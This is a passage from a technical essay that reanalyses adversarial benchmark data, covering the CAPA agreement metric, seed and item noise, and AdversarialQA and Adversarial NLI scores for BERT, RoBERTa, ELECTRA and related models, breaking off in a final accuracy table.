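c<sub>exp</sub> = q<sub>1</sub>q<sub>2</sub> + (1 − q<sub>1</sub>)(1 − q<sub>2</sub>) / (k − 1),

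and CAPA = (c<sub>obs</sub> − c<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − c<sub>exp</sub>). When the number of options varies, the average of 1/(k − 1) over the questions replaces the single fraction. If only the models' final answers are available, each chosen option gets a probability of 1.

In the earlier example, the two models had accuracies of 80% and 70%. If the task has three labels and the models give the same wrong label on 120 of their 150 common errors, observed agreement is 0.77, expected agreement is 0.56 + 0.06/2 = 0.59, and CAPA is 0.44. If they give the same wrong label on only 75, the number expected if they chose between the two wrong labels at random, CAPA falls to 0.33. Error consistency is 0.47 in both cases. When a task has only two labels, each example has only one wrong label, so CAPA calculated from final answers equals error consistency.

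Using probabilities also reduces the effect of close decisions. Goel and colleagues give the example of one model that assigns two options 49% and 51% and another that assigns them 51% and 49%. Their top answers differ although the models are almost identical. CAPA gives this pair an observed agreement of 0.50. It gives 0.51 to a pair with 99% and 51% on the same option, although a count of top answers would record disagreement for the first pair and agreement for the second. A drawback is that uncertainty lowers the measure. Two identical models that always give 80% to one option and 20% to the other have an observed agreement of only 0.68.

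CAPA isn't necessarily zero when the adversary fails every item, provided there are at least three options. But it can then compare only which wrong answers the models give.

Extractive question answering has no fixed list of options. For free-form answers, Goel and colleagues suggest counting identical answers and setting expected agreement to the product of the two models' accuracies. This assumes that independent models almost never make the same mistake, which is doubtful for reading comprehension. If a question asks for a person and the passage names three, only two wrong answers are plausible, so independent models may pick the same one by chance.

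### Comparing individual items despite seed noise

All these measures compare one trained version of each model, so they can't separate lasting differences between the models from differences caused by the random seed. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues faced this problem in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) when they looked for items on which a larger BERT does worse than a smaller one.

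When only one model of each size is trained, a list of the items that only the smaller one gets right may largely reflect random variation between training runs. On MNLI, BERT-Large was worse than the medium-sized BERT-Base on 4.5% of items and better on 7%. But two copies of BERT-Base fine-tuned with different seeds also gave different answers on about 8% of items, even though their accuracies differed by only 0.1 points, so the 4.5% could have been mostly noise. Comparing one BERT with one RoBERTa has the same problem.

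To separate real differences between model sizes from variation between runs, Zhong and colleagues pretrained ten models at each of five sizes, from BERT-Mini (4 layers) to BERT-Large (24 layers). They fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave them 50 models per size for each task. For every item, they calculated instance accuracy, the share of runs that answered it correctly. If BERT-Mini gets an item right in 90% of runs and BERT-Large in 20%, that is good evidence of a real difference, whereas a single run of each shows very little.

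With thousands of items, some large differences will still arise by luck. To estimate how many, Zhong and colleagues put five small and five large pretrained models in one group and the other five of each in a second group. Since the groups have the same make-up, any difference between them on an item is noise. BERT-Large was at least 40 points less accurate than BERT-Mini on 4.2% of the MNLI items, while the mixed groups produced gaps that large on 0.35%. Zhong and colleagues proved that the difference between these two figures is, on average, a lower limit on the true share of items where the larger model is worse. This limit is about 4% here, compared with an overall gain of 10 points in accuracy.

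For BERT-Base and BERT-Large, the lower bound was 1.2%, much less than the 4.5% from the simple comparison. The true figure may be higher than 1.2%, but the data doesn't show that it is.

Some of these items had bad labels. One of the researchers checked labels without knowing which group each item came from, and judged 66% correct among MNLI items that BERT-Mini nearly always got right and BERT-Large nearly always got wrong, compared with 86% among other items. Bad labels didn't explain all the cases, but the team read the rest and found no pattern. A model can evidently do worse on particular items consistently across runs without having a weakness that anyone can describe.

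The study also separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. For BERT-Large on MNLI, two fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model differed on 8.6% of items, and runs from different pretrained models differed on 10.1%. Most of the variation therefore came from fine-tuning. This suggests that a second pretraining run would leave most of BERT's errors on ordinary data unchanged. The result may not hold for adversarial data, where a model can get a much higher share of items right with some seeds and wrong with others.

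Applying the method to BERT and RoBERTa would require more than one pretrained model of each, but not many. Zhong and colleagues found that two per size were enough to show that some items really did get worse.

### Uncertainty over seeds and over test items

Repeating a training run shows how much a score depends on the seed. It doesn't show how much the score depends on the questions that happened to be in the test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with a standard result in statistics. If A(x, ε) is a model's score on question x with seed ε, then

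Var(A) = Var<sub>x</sub>(E<sub>ε</sub>[A]) + E<sub>x</sub>[Var<sub>ε</sub>(A)].

The first term on the right is data noise. It arises because some questions are harder than others, so another equally good set of questions would give a different score. The second is prediction noise, the variation in a model's results on a fixed question. Averaging over more runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

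Wang illustrates the difference with 100 true-or-false questions, of which one model gets 50 right and another 52. If neither model has any randomness, repeating the test always gives the same scores. But the standard deviation of each score across different sets of questions is about 5, so the second model's lead is no evidence that it is better.

Giving both models the same questions makes the estimate of the lead more precise, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores. In the example with accuracies of 80% and 70% on 1,000 items, the standard error of the 10-point lead is 1.9 points if each model answers a separate set of questions and 1.4 points if they answer the same set. A double difference subtracts the lead on one dataset from the lead on a separate dataset. If each lead has a standard error of 1.4 points, the standard error of the double difference is about 2 points, and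 its 95% confidence interval extends about 4 points either way. A double difference of 2 or 3 points on datasets of this size could therefore easily come from the choice of questions, however many seeds the researchers averaged over.

The kind of uncertainty that matters depends on the claim. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish a single pretrained model, which they call an artifact, from the procedure that produced it.

 

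Researchers need enough test items and fine-tuning runs to support a claim about one particular pretrained model. They also need several pretraining runs if the claim is about the procedure that produced the model, such as "BERT's training recipe leaves it with this weakness".

Sellam and colleagues extended the bootstrap to cover uncertainty from both pretraining seeds and test items. Their method resamples the seeds and, separately, the test items, both with replacement, then recalculates the average score. It repeats this many times. If researchers have many BERTs but only one RoBERTa, the method treats RoBERTa as a fixed baseline. The resulting interval covers variation among the BERTs and the test items, but not the variation that other RoBERTa pretraining runs might have shown.

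Even these intervals may be too narrow for adversarial data, because they assume that test items are independent, which is false when annotators reuse tricks. A thousand questions built on a few dozen tricks contain less information than a thousand unrelated ones, and a new group of annotators working against the same model might have found different tricks.

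## Reading comprehension questions written against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa

The three parts of AdversarialQA can be compared directly because Bartolo and colleagues changed only the model that annotators had to beat. Each part has 10,000 questions for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing, all about passages from SQuAD.

### Collecting and checking the questions

The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Of the 1,386 who completed a training task, 752 qualified, but the researchers later discarded all the questions from 99 of those workers because too many of their questions were poor. A worker earned $2 for a task of up to five questions that beat the model. In the instructions, the researchers warned workers against reusing words from the passage, since a model can often find an answer just by matching words.

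Annotators beat BiDAF on 59.4% of attempts, BERT on 47.1% and RoBERTa on 44.0%. The models they beat less often also did better on ordinary SQuAD questions, with F1 scores of 77.5 for BiDAF, 90.3 for BERT and 93.6 for RoBERTa.

A validation or test question stayed in the dataset if at least one of three other people gave an answer matching its writer's. About 88% of the questions written against BiDAF passed, compared with 85% for BERT and 83% for RoBERTa. Annotators evidently wrote more faulty, ambiguous or very hard questions when the adversary was stronger. The training questions didn't go through this check, so they probably contain more bad ones.

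The researchers also measured human performance on the questions that passed, scoring one randomly chosen validator's answer to each. F1 was 78.5 on the BiDAF test set, 76.9 on the BERT set and 73.7 on the RoBERTa set. These scores slightly overstate human performance, because the check had already removed every question that all three validators got wrong. Even so, only about 60% of people's answers exactly matched the question writer's, so a model that read as well as they did would still score far below 100.

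### Scores on the three sets

The table gives F1 on the test questions. "All data" means SQuAD plus the training questions from the three adversarial sets. Each score is an average over ten fine-tuning seeds. The BERT and RoBERTa models are therefore retrained versions of the adversaries, which is why they get some of the questions in their own sets right. The SQuAD scores use only one reference answer per question, so they are lower than the usual published ones.

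| Model | Fine-tuned on | SQuAD | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | SQuAD | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT | SQuAD | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| BiDAF | all data | 70.4 | 27.0 | 29.2 | 27.4 |
| BERT | all data | 87.2 | 71.0 | 62.2 | 54.2 |
| RoBERTa | all data | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |
| People | | | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

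Most of the difficulty carries over from one model to another. RoBERTa's F1 drops from 86.3 on SQuAD to 43.5 on the questions written against BERT, even though RoBERTa wasn't used to select them. People scored 76.9 on the same questions, so bad questions can't account for a drop of that size. BERT scores only 28.9 on the questions written against RoBERTa.

On the RoBERTa set, BERT leads by 2.2 points when both models have trained only on SQuAD and by 1.5 points when they have trained on all the data. RoBERTa's leads on the BERT set are larger, at 7.6 and 2.9 points respectively. Bartolo and colleagues based their suggestion of inherent weaknesses on the results after full training.

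RoBERTa beats BERT on both the questions written against BiDAF and those written against BERT, so its lead on the BERT set could come from being the better model in general. The BERT set is especially hard for BERT only if RoBERTa's lead is larger there than on comparable questions selected without using either model.

### Double differences

The paper doesn't report double differences, but they can be calculated from its published averages. The BiDAF set can serve as the neutral case, because its questions weren't written against BERT or RoBERTa. A model's handicap is then its lead over the other model on the BiDAF set, in points, minus its lead on the set written against it. A lead is negative if the model scored lower than the other.

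| Calculated from the published F1 averages | Fine-tuned on SQuAD | Fine-tuned on all data |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa's lead on the BiDAF set | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| RoBERTa's lead on the BERT set | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| RoBERTa's lead on the RoBERTa set | −2.2 | −1.5 |
| Double difference (BERT set minus RoBERTa set) | 9.8 | 4.4 |
| BERT's handicap on the BERT set | 3.8 | −0.2 |
| RoBERTa's handicap on the RoBERTa set | 6.0 | 4.6 |

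Adversarial training removes BERT's special weakness but reduces RoBERTa's only from 6.0 to 4.6 points. This suggests that BERT's weakness came mostly from a gap in SQuAD that the new questions filled.

However, the result depends on the choice of neutral case. On the SQuAD test questions, RoBERTa is 0.3 points behind BERT after full training. If SQuAD is the neutral case, BERT's remaining handicap is 3.2 points and RoBERTa's is only 1.2, which reverses the conclusion. The double difference is 4.4 either way, because it doesn't use the neutral case. SQuAD is so much easier for both models that a gap there may not be comparable with one on the adversarial sets, while the BiDAF set contains more comparison questions, which RoBERTa may be unusually good at.

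BERT models trained only on SQuAD with new seeds averaged 35.9 on the BERT test set in the table above, but 29.4 in a separate experiment on retraining the adversaries. The corresponding figures for BiDAF and RoBERTa are the same in both. With the lower BERT score, the double difference before adversarial training would be 16.3 points instead of 9.8, so its exact size is doubtful.

Comparing RoBERTa with a model that wasn't an adversary for any of the sets is another way to separate its handicap on the questions written against it from those questions' general difficulty. A follow-up to the original study, *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), trained ELECTRA-Large on SQuAD and all the adversarial questions. ELECTRA scored 76.5 on the BiDAF set, 68.1 on the BERT set and 58.0 on the RoBERTa set. RoBERTa models trained on the same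 data averaged 73.9, 64.8 and 53.1. ELECTRA's lead was 2.6 points on the BiDAF set and 4.9 on the RoBERTa set, which puts RoBERTa's handicap at 2.3 points.

ELECTRA's lead over the original study's BERT models instead shrinks, from 5.5 points on the BiDAF set to 3.8 on the RoBERTa set, so BERT does 1.7 points better on the RoBERTa set than this comparison predicts. The reversal seems to come partly from RoBERTa doing unusually badly on its own set and partly from BERT doing unusually well there. On the BERT set, BERT's handicap relative to ELECTRA is only 0.4 points, which agrees with the calculation that used the BiDAF set. The ELECTRA scores come from a single run, though, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

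### Is a gap of 1.5 points secure?

The variation between seeds is too small to explain BERT's lead on the RoBERTa set. After training on all the data, each model's F1 has a standard deviation of 1.0 across its ten runs. The standard error is therefore about 0.3 points for each average and about 0.45 for the difference between them. BERT's lead is 1.5 points, more than three times the standard error of the difference.

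BERT's lead on the RoBERTa set also appears with all nine combinations of data used to fine-tune the two models. These combinations range from 10,000 SQuAD questions to all the data together. BERT scored 0.2 to 2.6 points higher on the RoBERTa set, and RoBERTa scored 1.9 to 7.6 points higher on the BERT set. But all nine comparisons use the same two pretrained models and the same 1,000 questions in each test set, so if BERT happened to suit the RoBERTa questions, it would have come out ahead repeatedly.

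The choice of questions leaves more room for doubt. Exact match is the easier score to work with, since every answer is simply right or wrong, and here BERT's lead is 43.0% to 41.6%. With 1,000 independent questions, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Both models answer the same questions, so the error of their difference depends on the correlation r between their results. Using the formula for paired scores that Wang recommends, and treating the two errors as equal,

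standard error of the difference ≈ 1.6 × √(2(1 − r)).

This gives a standard error of 1.6 points if r is 0.5 and 1.0 if r is 0.8. The lead of 1.4 points would be between 0.9 and 1.4 standard errors, well short of the usual threshold of 1.96. It would reach that threshold only if r were about 0.9 or higher. Averaging over ten runs should reduce these errors a little, but the published averages don't show by how much.

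The questions aren't independent either, which has the opposite effect. The 1,000 test questions in the RoBERTa set come from 333 passages, about three per passage. If BERT does better than RoBERTa on one awkward passage, it may score higher on all three questions about it. For datasets like SQuAD, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat the questions about one passage as a group. If the difference between the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.2 among questions about the same passage, the standard error would be about 18% larger.

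The follow-up study shows how much scores can depend on the sample of questions. Its RoBERTa models, trained on all the data, averaged 53.1 F1 on the RoBERTa test set but only 46.6 on the validation set, which also has 1,000 questions. Exact match was 5.3 points lower on the validation set, a difference more than twice the standard error for independent questions. People also found the validation questions a little harder. The gap between two models should vary less, because a harder sample lowers both scores, but a change of a point or two wouldn't be surprising.

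There is fairly good evidence that RoBERTa's advantage shrinks between the BERT set and the RoBERTa set, but much weaker evidence that BERT is better on the RoBERTa set. The double difference, which measures this shrinkage, is also 4.4 points in exact match after training on all the data. If each lead has a standard error between 1.0 and 1.6 points, the double difference has a standard error between 1.4 and 2.2 points, so it is two to three standard errors from zero.

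### The gap on other datasets

A change in the gap between two models, even a reliable one, may not come from the choice of adversary. Bartolo and colleagues also tested their models on DROP, whose questions often require comparisons or arithmetic, and on NaturalQuestions, which consists of Google queries. After training on 10,000 SQuAD questions, RoBERTa scored 10.5 points higher than BERT on DROP but 5.4 points lower on NaturalQuestions.

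BERT beat RoBERTa on NaturalQuestions, which was not collected adversarially. It also did so after training on each of the adversarial sets, though by smaller margins of 0.8 to 2.9 points. RoBERTa's deficit on the set written against it is no larger than differences that come from changing the kind of question. The reversal alone is therefore weaker evidence that this set uncovered a weakness in RoBERTa.

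Large benchmarks usually agree more closely than this about which models are best. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained and tested 20 kinds of model, including BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, on each of six sets of human-written questions. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank all the models the same way and −1 if the rankings are opposite. Between pairs of benchmarks, τ ranged from 0.69 to 0.94. Ignoring ties, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in opposite orders is (1 − τ)/2, which here is between 3% and 15%.

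Reversals are most likely between models of similar skill, and BERT and RoBERTa score almost the same on the SQuAD test questions. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) found that a fine-tuned model's SQuAD score largely predicted its average score on 15 other datasets. So neither BERT nor RoBERTa should have much of an advantage on other datasets, and small differences could easily favor either model.

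An adversary can also affect how a dataset ranks models weaker than itself. Liu, Lee and their colleagues examined ReCoRD, a fill-in-the-blank benchmark whose creators had removed every example that a model called SAN answered correctly. ReCoRD and SQuAD ranked models stronger than SAN similarly but disagreed about weaker ones. The researchers thought the filtering might have caused the disagreement. If the same applies to AdversarialQA, the questions written against RoBERTa are a poor guide to whether BERT or RoBERTa is better, because neither is stronger than the adversary.

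### What kinds of questions beat each model

If BERT and RoBERTa have different weaknesses, annotators should have found different ways to beat them. Bartolo and colleagues looked for such differences by reading 100 validation questions from each set and giving each one up to three labels for what a reader has to do to answer it.

The passage states the answer almost word for word in 57% of the SQuAD questions but in only 8% of the questions written against BiDAF. The adversarial questions more often paraphrase the passage or require the reader to use outside knowledge or combine facts from several sentences. For example, "Into what family did the artist who represented the Art Deco style marry?" takes several steps because the passage gives the artist's name, her style and her husband in different places. Multi-step questions and those needing outside knowledge became more common as the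 adversary got stronger.

Comparison questions are the clearest sign of a weakness specific to BiDAF. They make up 11% of the BiDAF set, 1% of the BERT set and 3% of the RoBERTa set. One such question asks which of two people was elected earlier, when the passage gives only the dates. Annotators probably found that comparisons worked better against BiDAF than against the newer models. BiDAF also scored only 8.6 F1 on DROP, where 60% of the sampled questions involve comparisons, while BERT scored 28.9 and RoBERTa 39.4. However, DROP isn't an independent check, because its questions were also written against BiDAF.

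The differences between the BERT and RoBERTa sets are less clear. Rates of 1% and 3% in samples of 100 amount to one question and three, which could easily be chance. The sets are also similar in answer length, which averages 3.0 words for BERT and 3.2 for RoBERTa, and in the longest phrase shared by a question and its passage, which averages 2.1 words in one and 2.0 in the other. The labels don't reveal any kind of question that would explain the reversal, but they are broad and the samples are small, so they could miss a narrow weakness, such as trouble with one way of referring to people.

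### Training on another model's errors

Bartolo and colleagues tested how much the three sets have in common by fine-tuning the models on 10,000 questions from one source at a time. If each set mainly reflected errors peculiar to the model it was written against, training on one should improve performance on another only slightly. The table gives F1 on the RoBERTa test set.

| Fine-tuned on 10,000 questions from | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
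|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 13.5 | 23.0 | 22.1 |
| BiDAF set | 13.5 | 42.5 | 39.9 |
| BERT set | 15.0 | 40.0 | 38.8 |
| RoBERTa set | 16.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 |

RoBERTa gained 18.9 points from training on questions written against itself and 17.8 from training on questions written against BiDAF, a much weaker model with a different design. RoBERTa therefore got almost all the benefit without training on its own errors. BERT did slightly better on the RoBERTa set after training on the BiDAF set than after training on the RoBERTa set.

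When the training data also included all of SQuAD, questions from the RoBERTa set had a somewhat larger advantage. RoBERTa scored 45.9 on its own set after training on SQuAD and the RoBERTa questions, 3.5 points more than with the BiDAF questions. BERT gained a similar amount, 3.7 points. Fixing a weakness specific to RoBERTa should have helped RoBERTa more, so the extra gain probably came from training on questions similar to those in the test.

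BiDAF learned little from the questions written against it. On questions of this kind, it scored 11.6 after training on them, compared with 15.7 after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions. Training on all the data together raised its score only to 27.0.

More questions of the same kind probably wouldn't have closed RoBERTa's remaining gap. In the follow-up study, its performance began to level off at 5,000 to 6,000 adversarial training questions, and going from 8,000 to 10,000 added only 0.5 F1 points. Training RoBERTa on about 315,000 questions generated by another model, before the human-written ones, raised its F1 on the RoBERTa set from 53.1 to 58.0. The pretrained model was therefore capable of better results than ordinary adversarial training had produced.

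RoBERTa can also score higher on the RoBERTa set without becoming much harder to fool. In the follow-up study, adding the adversarial questions to the SQuAD training data raised its F1 on that set from 26.4 to 53.1. When new annotators wrote questions for both versions, they found valid errors on 20.7% of attempts against the model trained only on SQuAD and 17.6% against the one also trained on adversarial questions, averaged over annotators.

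### A randomized comparison with BERT and ELECTRA

Bartolo and colleagues compared their adversarial questions with questions from SQuAD, which different people had written several years earlier. Some of the benefit of adversarial training might therefore come from the new annotators or instructions. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues avoided this problem in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021) by randomly assigning workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT-Large, another tried to fool ELECTRA-Large, and the third wrote ordinary questions without a model. All three saw the same passages, the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles.

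Workers earned $0.75 for writing five questions about a passage, and those writing against a model earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it. AdversarialQA combines trying to fool a model with succeeding, but here the researchers could separate the two. One training set held the questions that had fooled the model, and another held an equal number for each passage, chosen at random from all the questions written against it. A third had the same number of ordinary questions.

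RoBERTa was not an adversary in this study, so its results show how training on data written against one model affects another. The table gives its F1 after training on about 11,300 questions of each kind. The first three columns are the AdversarialQA validation sets, and the last is NewsQA, a set of questions that people wrote about news articles without an adversary model.

| RoBERTa fine-tuned on | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set | NewsQA |
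|---|---|---|---|---|
| questions that fooled BERT | 61.9 | 42.5 | 32.2 | 50.7 |
| random questions written against BERT | 63.4 | 43.6 | 31.6 | 56.1 |
| ordinary questions | 55.0 | 32.1 | 23.4 | 61.9 |

Training RoBERTa on questions written against BERT improved its score by about 8 or 9 points on questions that RoBERTa had answered incorrectly. The gain was nearly the same whether or not the training questions had fooled BERT, so BERT's particular mistakes contributed little to it. People who are trying to beat a model evidently write a harder kind of question, and training on those questions helps with others of that kind.

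The benefit also didn't extend to ordinary questions. On NewsQA, RoBERTa scored 11 points lower after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones. Kaushik and colleagues found similar losses on most of the 12 other datasets they tested, though not for RoBERTa on DROP, which is itself adversarial. Bartolo and colleagues had avoided such losses on SQuAD by keeping its original questions in the training data.

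BERT gained much less than RoBERTa from training on the questions written against BERT. On the BERT set, BERT's F1 was 24.7 after training on questions that had fooled it and 24.6 after training on ordinary ones. Similarly, training on questions that had fooled ELECTRA barely improved ELECTRA's score on the RoBERTa set, but it raised RoBERTa's score by 3.8 points.

The AdversarialQA results suggest that a model can learn from its own errors. BERT's F1 on the BERT set rose from 27.3 to 47.9 when it trained on questions from that set instead of SQuAD. Those training questions came from the same collection as the test questions, while Kaushik and colleagues tested on a different collection, which makes transfer harder. RoBERTa may also be better at learning from a small number of difficult questions. The BERT results had a standard deviation of about 4 points between runs on the BERT set, so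 the experiment could have missed a small gain.

Workers were assigned to groups at random, so differences between the groups' questions can be attributed to the presence of the model. Workers wrote fewer questions about dates against both models, probably because the models answered those well. In samples of 100, 18 of the questions written against BERT required numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of the ordinary ones. Questions written against ELECTRA showed no such increase, with 9 compared with 10 of the ordinary ones. Workers may have discovered that BERT was weak with numbers and that ELECTRA, which has nearly the same architecture, was not, but samples this small can only suggest it.

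## Natural language inference examples written against BERT and RoBERTa

Nie and colleagues found much larger gaps between models than those in AdversarialQA. In one comparison, BERT outscored RoBERTa by more than 20 points on examples written against RoBERTa. These gaps are harder to interpret, because the rounds of Adversarial NLI differ in more than the model the examples were written against, and many scores are no better than guessing.

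### What changed between the rounds

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | BERT-Large | several RoBERTa runs | several RoBERTa runs |
| Adversary's fine-tuning data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, A1 | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, A1, A2 |
| Source of the premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, transcripts, how-to guides |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
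| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Average attempts per premise | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Confirmed model errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with evidence. The last row gives the share of all human-written examples that both fooled the model and passed a check by other people. RoBERTa was clearly harder to fool than BERT, and on the Wikipedia premises in round 3 the share was only 6.9%. Some of that improvement may come from the extra fine-tuning data rather than RoBERTa's pretraining.

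Many apparent errors were bad examples. The checkers confirmed about 62% of the apparent errors in round 1 and only about half in rounds 2 and 3. In the remaining development and test examples, they agreed with the writer's label 84% to 86% of the time, about as often as in SNLI and MNLI.

Part of each test set comes from writers whose examples never appear in the training data, so a model can't do well on that part just by learning particular writers' habits.

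### Scores across the rounds

The table gives accuracy on the three test sets and on one of MNLI's two development sets. "All data" means SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and the training examples from all three rounds.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | A1 | A2 | A3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| BERT | all data | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |
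| XLNet | all data | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa | all data | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa, hypotheses only | all data | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 60.2 |

Annotators wrote the A1 examples to fool the same BERT model that scores zero on them. When both models are trained only on SNLI and MNLI, BERT scores 3.5 points higher than RoBERTa on A2 and 6.7 points higher on A3, but all four scores are below the 33% expected from guessing.

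After training on all the data, BERT no longer leads on any round, so there is no asymmetric failure. RoBERTa is ahead by 16.4 points on A1, 0.6 on A2 and 0.9 on A3, compared with 5.0 on MNLI. Its lead is therefore 15.8 points larger on A1 than on A2. If MNLI is the neutral case, BERT's handicap on A1 is 11.4 points, and RoBERTa's is 4.4 on A2 and 4.1 on A3.

RoBERTa's lead on A2 and A3 may also be small because it and BERT both rely largely on the wording of the hypotheses in those rounds, which would keep their scores close whatever their skill at inference. Nie and colleagues trained and tested the RoBERTa model in the last row on hypotheses alone, so it could only learn which wordings tend to go with which label. Seeing the premises raises RoBERTa's accuracy by 31 points on MNLI and 24 on A1, but by only 2.6 on A2 and 1.6 on A3. Part of RoBERTa's apparent handicap may therefore come from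 the difficulty of the data.

The models also seem to have learned some habits of particular writers, because they scored lower on examples from writers who were absent from the training data. On these examples, the fully trained BERT scored 44.2%, compared with 49.3% on the test sets as a whole. RoBERTa's score fell from 53.7% to 49.7%, and XLNet's from 55.1% to 52.0%. Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible. But when RoBERTa was trained only on SNLI and MNLI, its score didn't fall, so these examples don't seem to be harder in themselves.

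### The claim that BERT and XLNet outperform RoBERTa

Nie and colleagues compared BERT and XLNet with the RoBERTa adversary from round 3, but only BERT and XLNet had trained on examples from that round. BERT scored 43.5% on A3, XLNet scored 48.3%, and the adversary scored 20.4%. When RoBERTa is trained on the same data, it scores 44.4%, slightly more than BERT.

The fairest comparison on A3 is between the RoBERTa adversary and a BERT trained on SNLI, MNLI, A1 and A2. BERT scored 33.4%, 13 points more than RoBERTa, which had the same training data plus FEVER. With 1,200 test examples, a gap that large is very unlikely to come from the choice of examples. The corresponding scores on A2 are 32.6% for BERT and 19.3% for RoBERTa.

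Selection accounts for some of this gap, because every A3 example had to fool whichever RoBERTa run the software picked. Nie and colleagues don't say how many runs there were. If there were three, and 20.4% is the average accuracy across them, each run would have correctly answered about 31% of the examples written against the other two.

RoBERTa models that played no part in collecting A3 still do badly on it. They score 22.1% after training on SNLI and MNLI, 22.4% with FEVER added, and 22.0% with A1 added as well. BERT scores 28.8% with SNLI and MNLI and 29.3% with A1 added, so it leads by about 7 points when neither model was used to collect the data. Changing the fine-tuning data evidently leaves many of RoBERTa's errors in place, which is good evidence that they come from the pretrained model that all the RoBERTa versions share, or at least from its combination with SNLI and MNLI.

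Training on more examples reduced these errors, though. When Nie and colleagues added the A2 training examples, RoBERTa's accuracy on A2 rose from 19.3% to 44.3%, while BERT's rose from 32.6% to 45.2%. RoBERTa almost caught up with BERT, even though the selection effect had lowered its starting score. This counts against Nie and colleagues' view that more examples alone could not fix RoBERTa's weaknesses, but some of the gain may have come from cues in the wording of the hypotheses.

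BERT's 33.4% on A3 also matches random guessing. BERT does better than RoBERTa, but its score doesn't show that it can do the kind of inference RoBERTa gets wrong.

### Why a model can score below chance

A model that scores 22% must be drawn towards wrong answers, because guessing among the three labels would score about 33%. In one A2 example, the premise contrasts melee weapons, used in hand-to-hand combat, with ranged weapons. The hypothesis, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", contradicts the premise, but RoBERTa predicted entailment. Most of the words in the hypothesis also occur in the premise, and a second model that relied on such overlap would probably make the same mistake.

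A simple model shows how this lowers scores. Each example has a correct label, the wrong label that the adversary chose, and a third label. Suppose a model has no relevant skill, repeats the adversary's label with probability s, and otherwise picks evenly between the other two. Its expected accuracy is

a = (1 − s) / 2, so s = 1 − 2a.

If s is one third, the model is guessing and accuracy is 33%. If s is 1, it copies every error and accuracy is zero.

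When trained only on SNLI and MNLI, BERT scores 28.8% on A3 and RoBERTa 22.1%. These scores imply that BERT repeats the adversary's error on about 42% of the examples and RoBERTa on about 56%. On A2, the figures are 42% and 49%. Guessing would repeat the error 33% of the time, so BERT seems to share some of the weakness. It may score higher than RoBERTa only because the same cues mislead it less often.

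BERT might also have some real skill. Suppose a model can solve a share g of the examples and behaves as before on the rest. Then

a = g + (1 − g)(1 − s) / 2.

If the cues mislead BERT as often as RoBERTa, with s at 56%, BERT would need to solve only about 9% of the A3 examples to score 28.8%, and about 15% to reach its later score of 33.4%. Accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations, but BERT's wrong answers could. If BERT has no skill and is misled less often, about 60% of its errors on A3 should repeat the adversary's label. If it has some skill and is misled as often as RoBERTa, about 72% should.

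The estimates also assume that the answer key is right and that a model that doesn't repeat the adversary's error has no preference between the other two labels. A wrong label in the key would make a correct answer count as an error. A tendency to avoid "neutral", for example, could raise or lower a model's score, depending on which errors the adversary made. The examples don't have to be equally misleading, because s is an average.

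The A3 estimate for RoBERTa is less certain than the A2 estimate. Nie and colleagues also report development set scores, and RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 24.8% on A2, close to its test score, but 31.1% on A3. Using the A3 development score would reduce s from 56% to 38%. The BERT adversary scored 32% on the same set, according to Williams and colleagues, so BERT's lead would almost disappear. The 31.1% may be a mistake, because it is also RoBERTa's score on the three test sets combined, and the RoBERTa adversary from round 2 scored 22% on both the development and test sets of A3. But a RoBERTa trained on a smaller sample of SNLI and MNLI scored 27.1% on the development set, which is also higher than the test result.

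The misleading cues in A3 seem to depend on the premise. A RoBERTa model trained only on the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI scored 32.2% on the A3 test set, about the same as guessing, while the model given both premises and hypotheses scored lower, at 22.1%. Relying on word overlap could explain this result, but so could many other faulty ways of comparing the two texts.

### Comparing RoBERTa with models that weren't adversaries

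BERT isn't a good standard for judging RoBERTa's handicap, because examples were written against BERT too. In 2022, Williams and colleagues published a revised version of their study with four models that weren't used to collect the data. These were XLNet, ELECTRA, BART (which learns to reconstruct damaged text) and ALBERT (a variant of BERT that uses the same layer twelve times). The researchers fine-tuned these models and a new RoBERTa on the same data, including all three rounds, and tested them on the development sets.

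| Accuracy (%) | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 74 | 51 | 46 |
| BART-Large | 74 | 52 | 50 |
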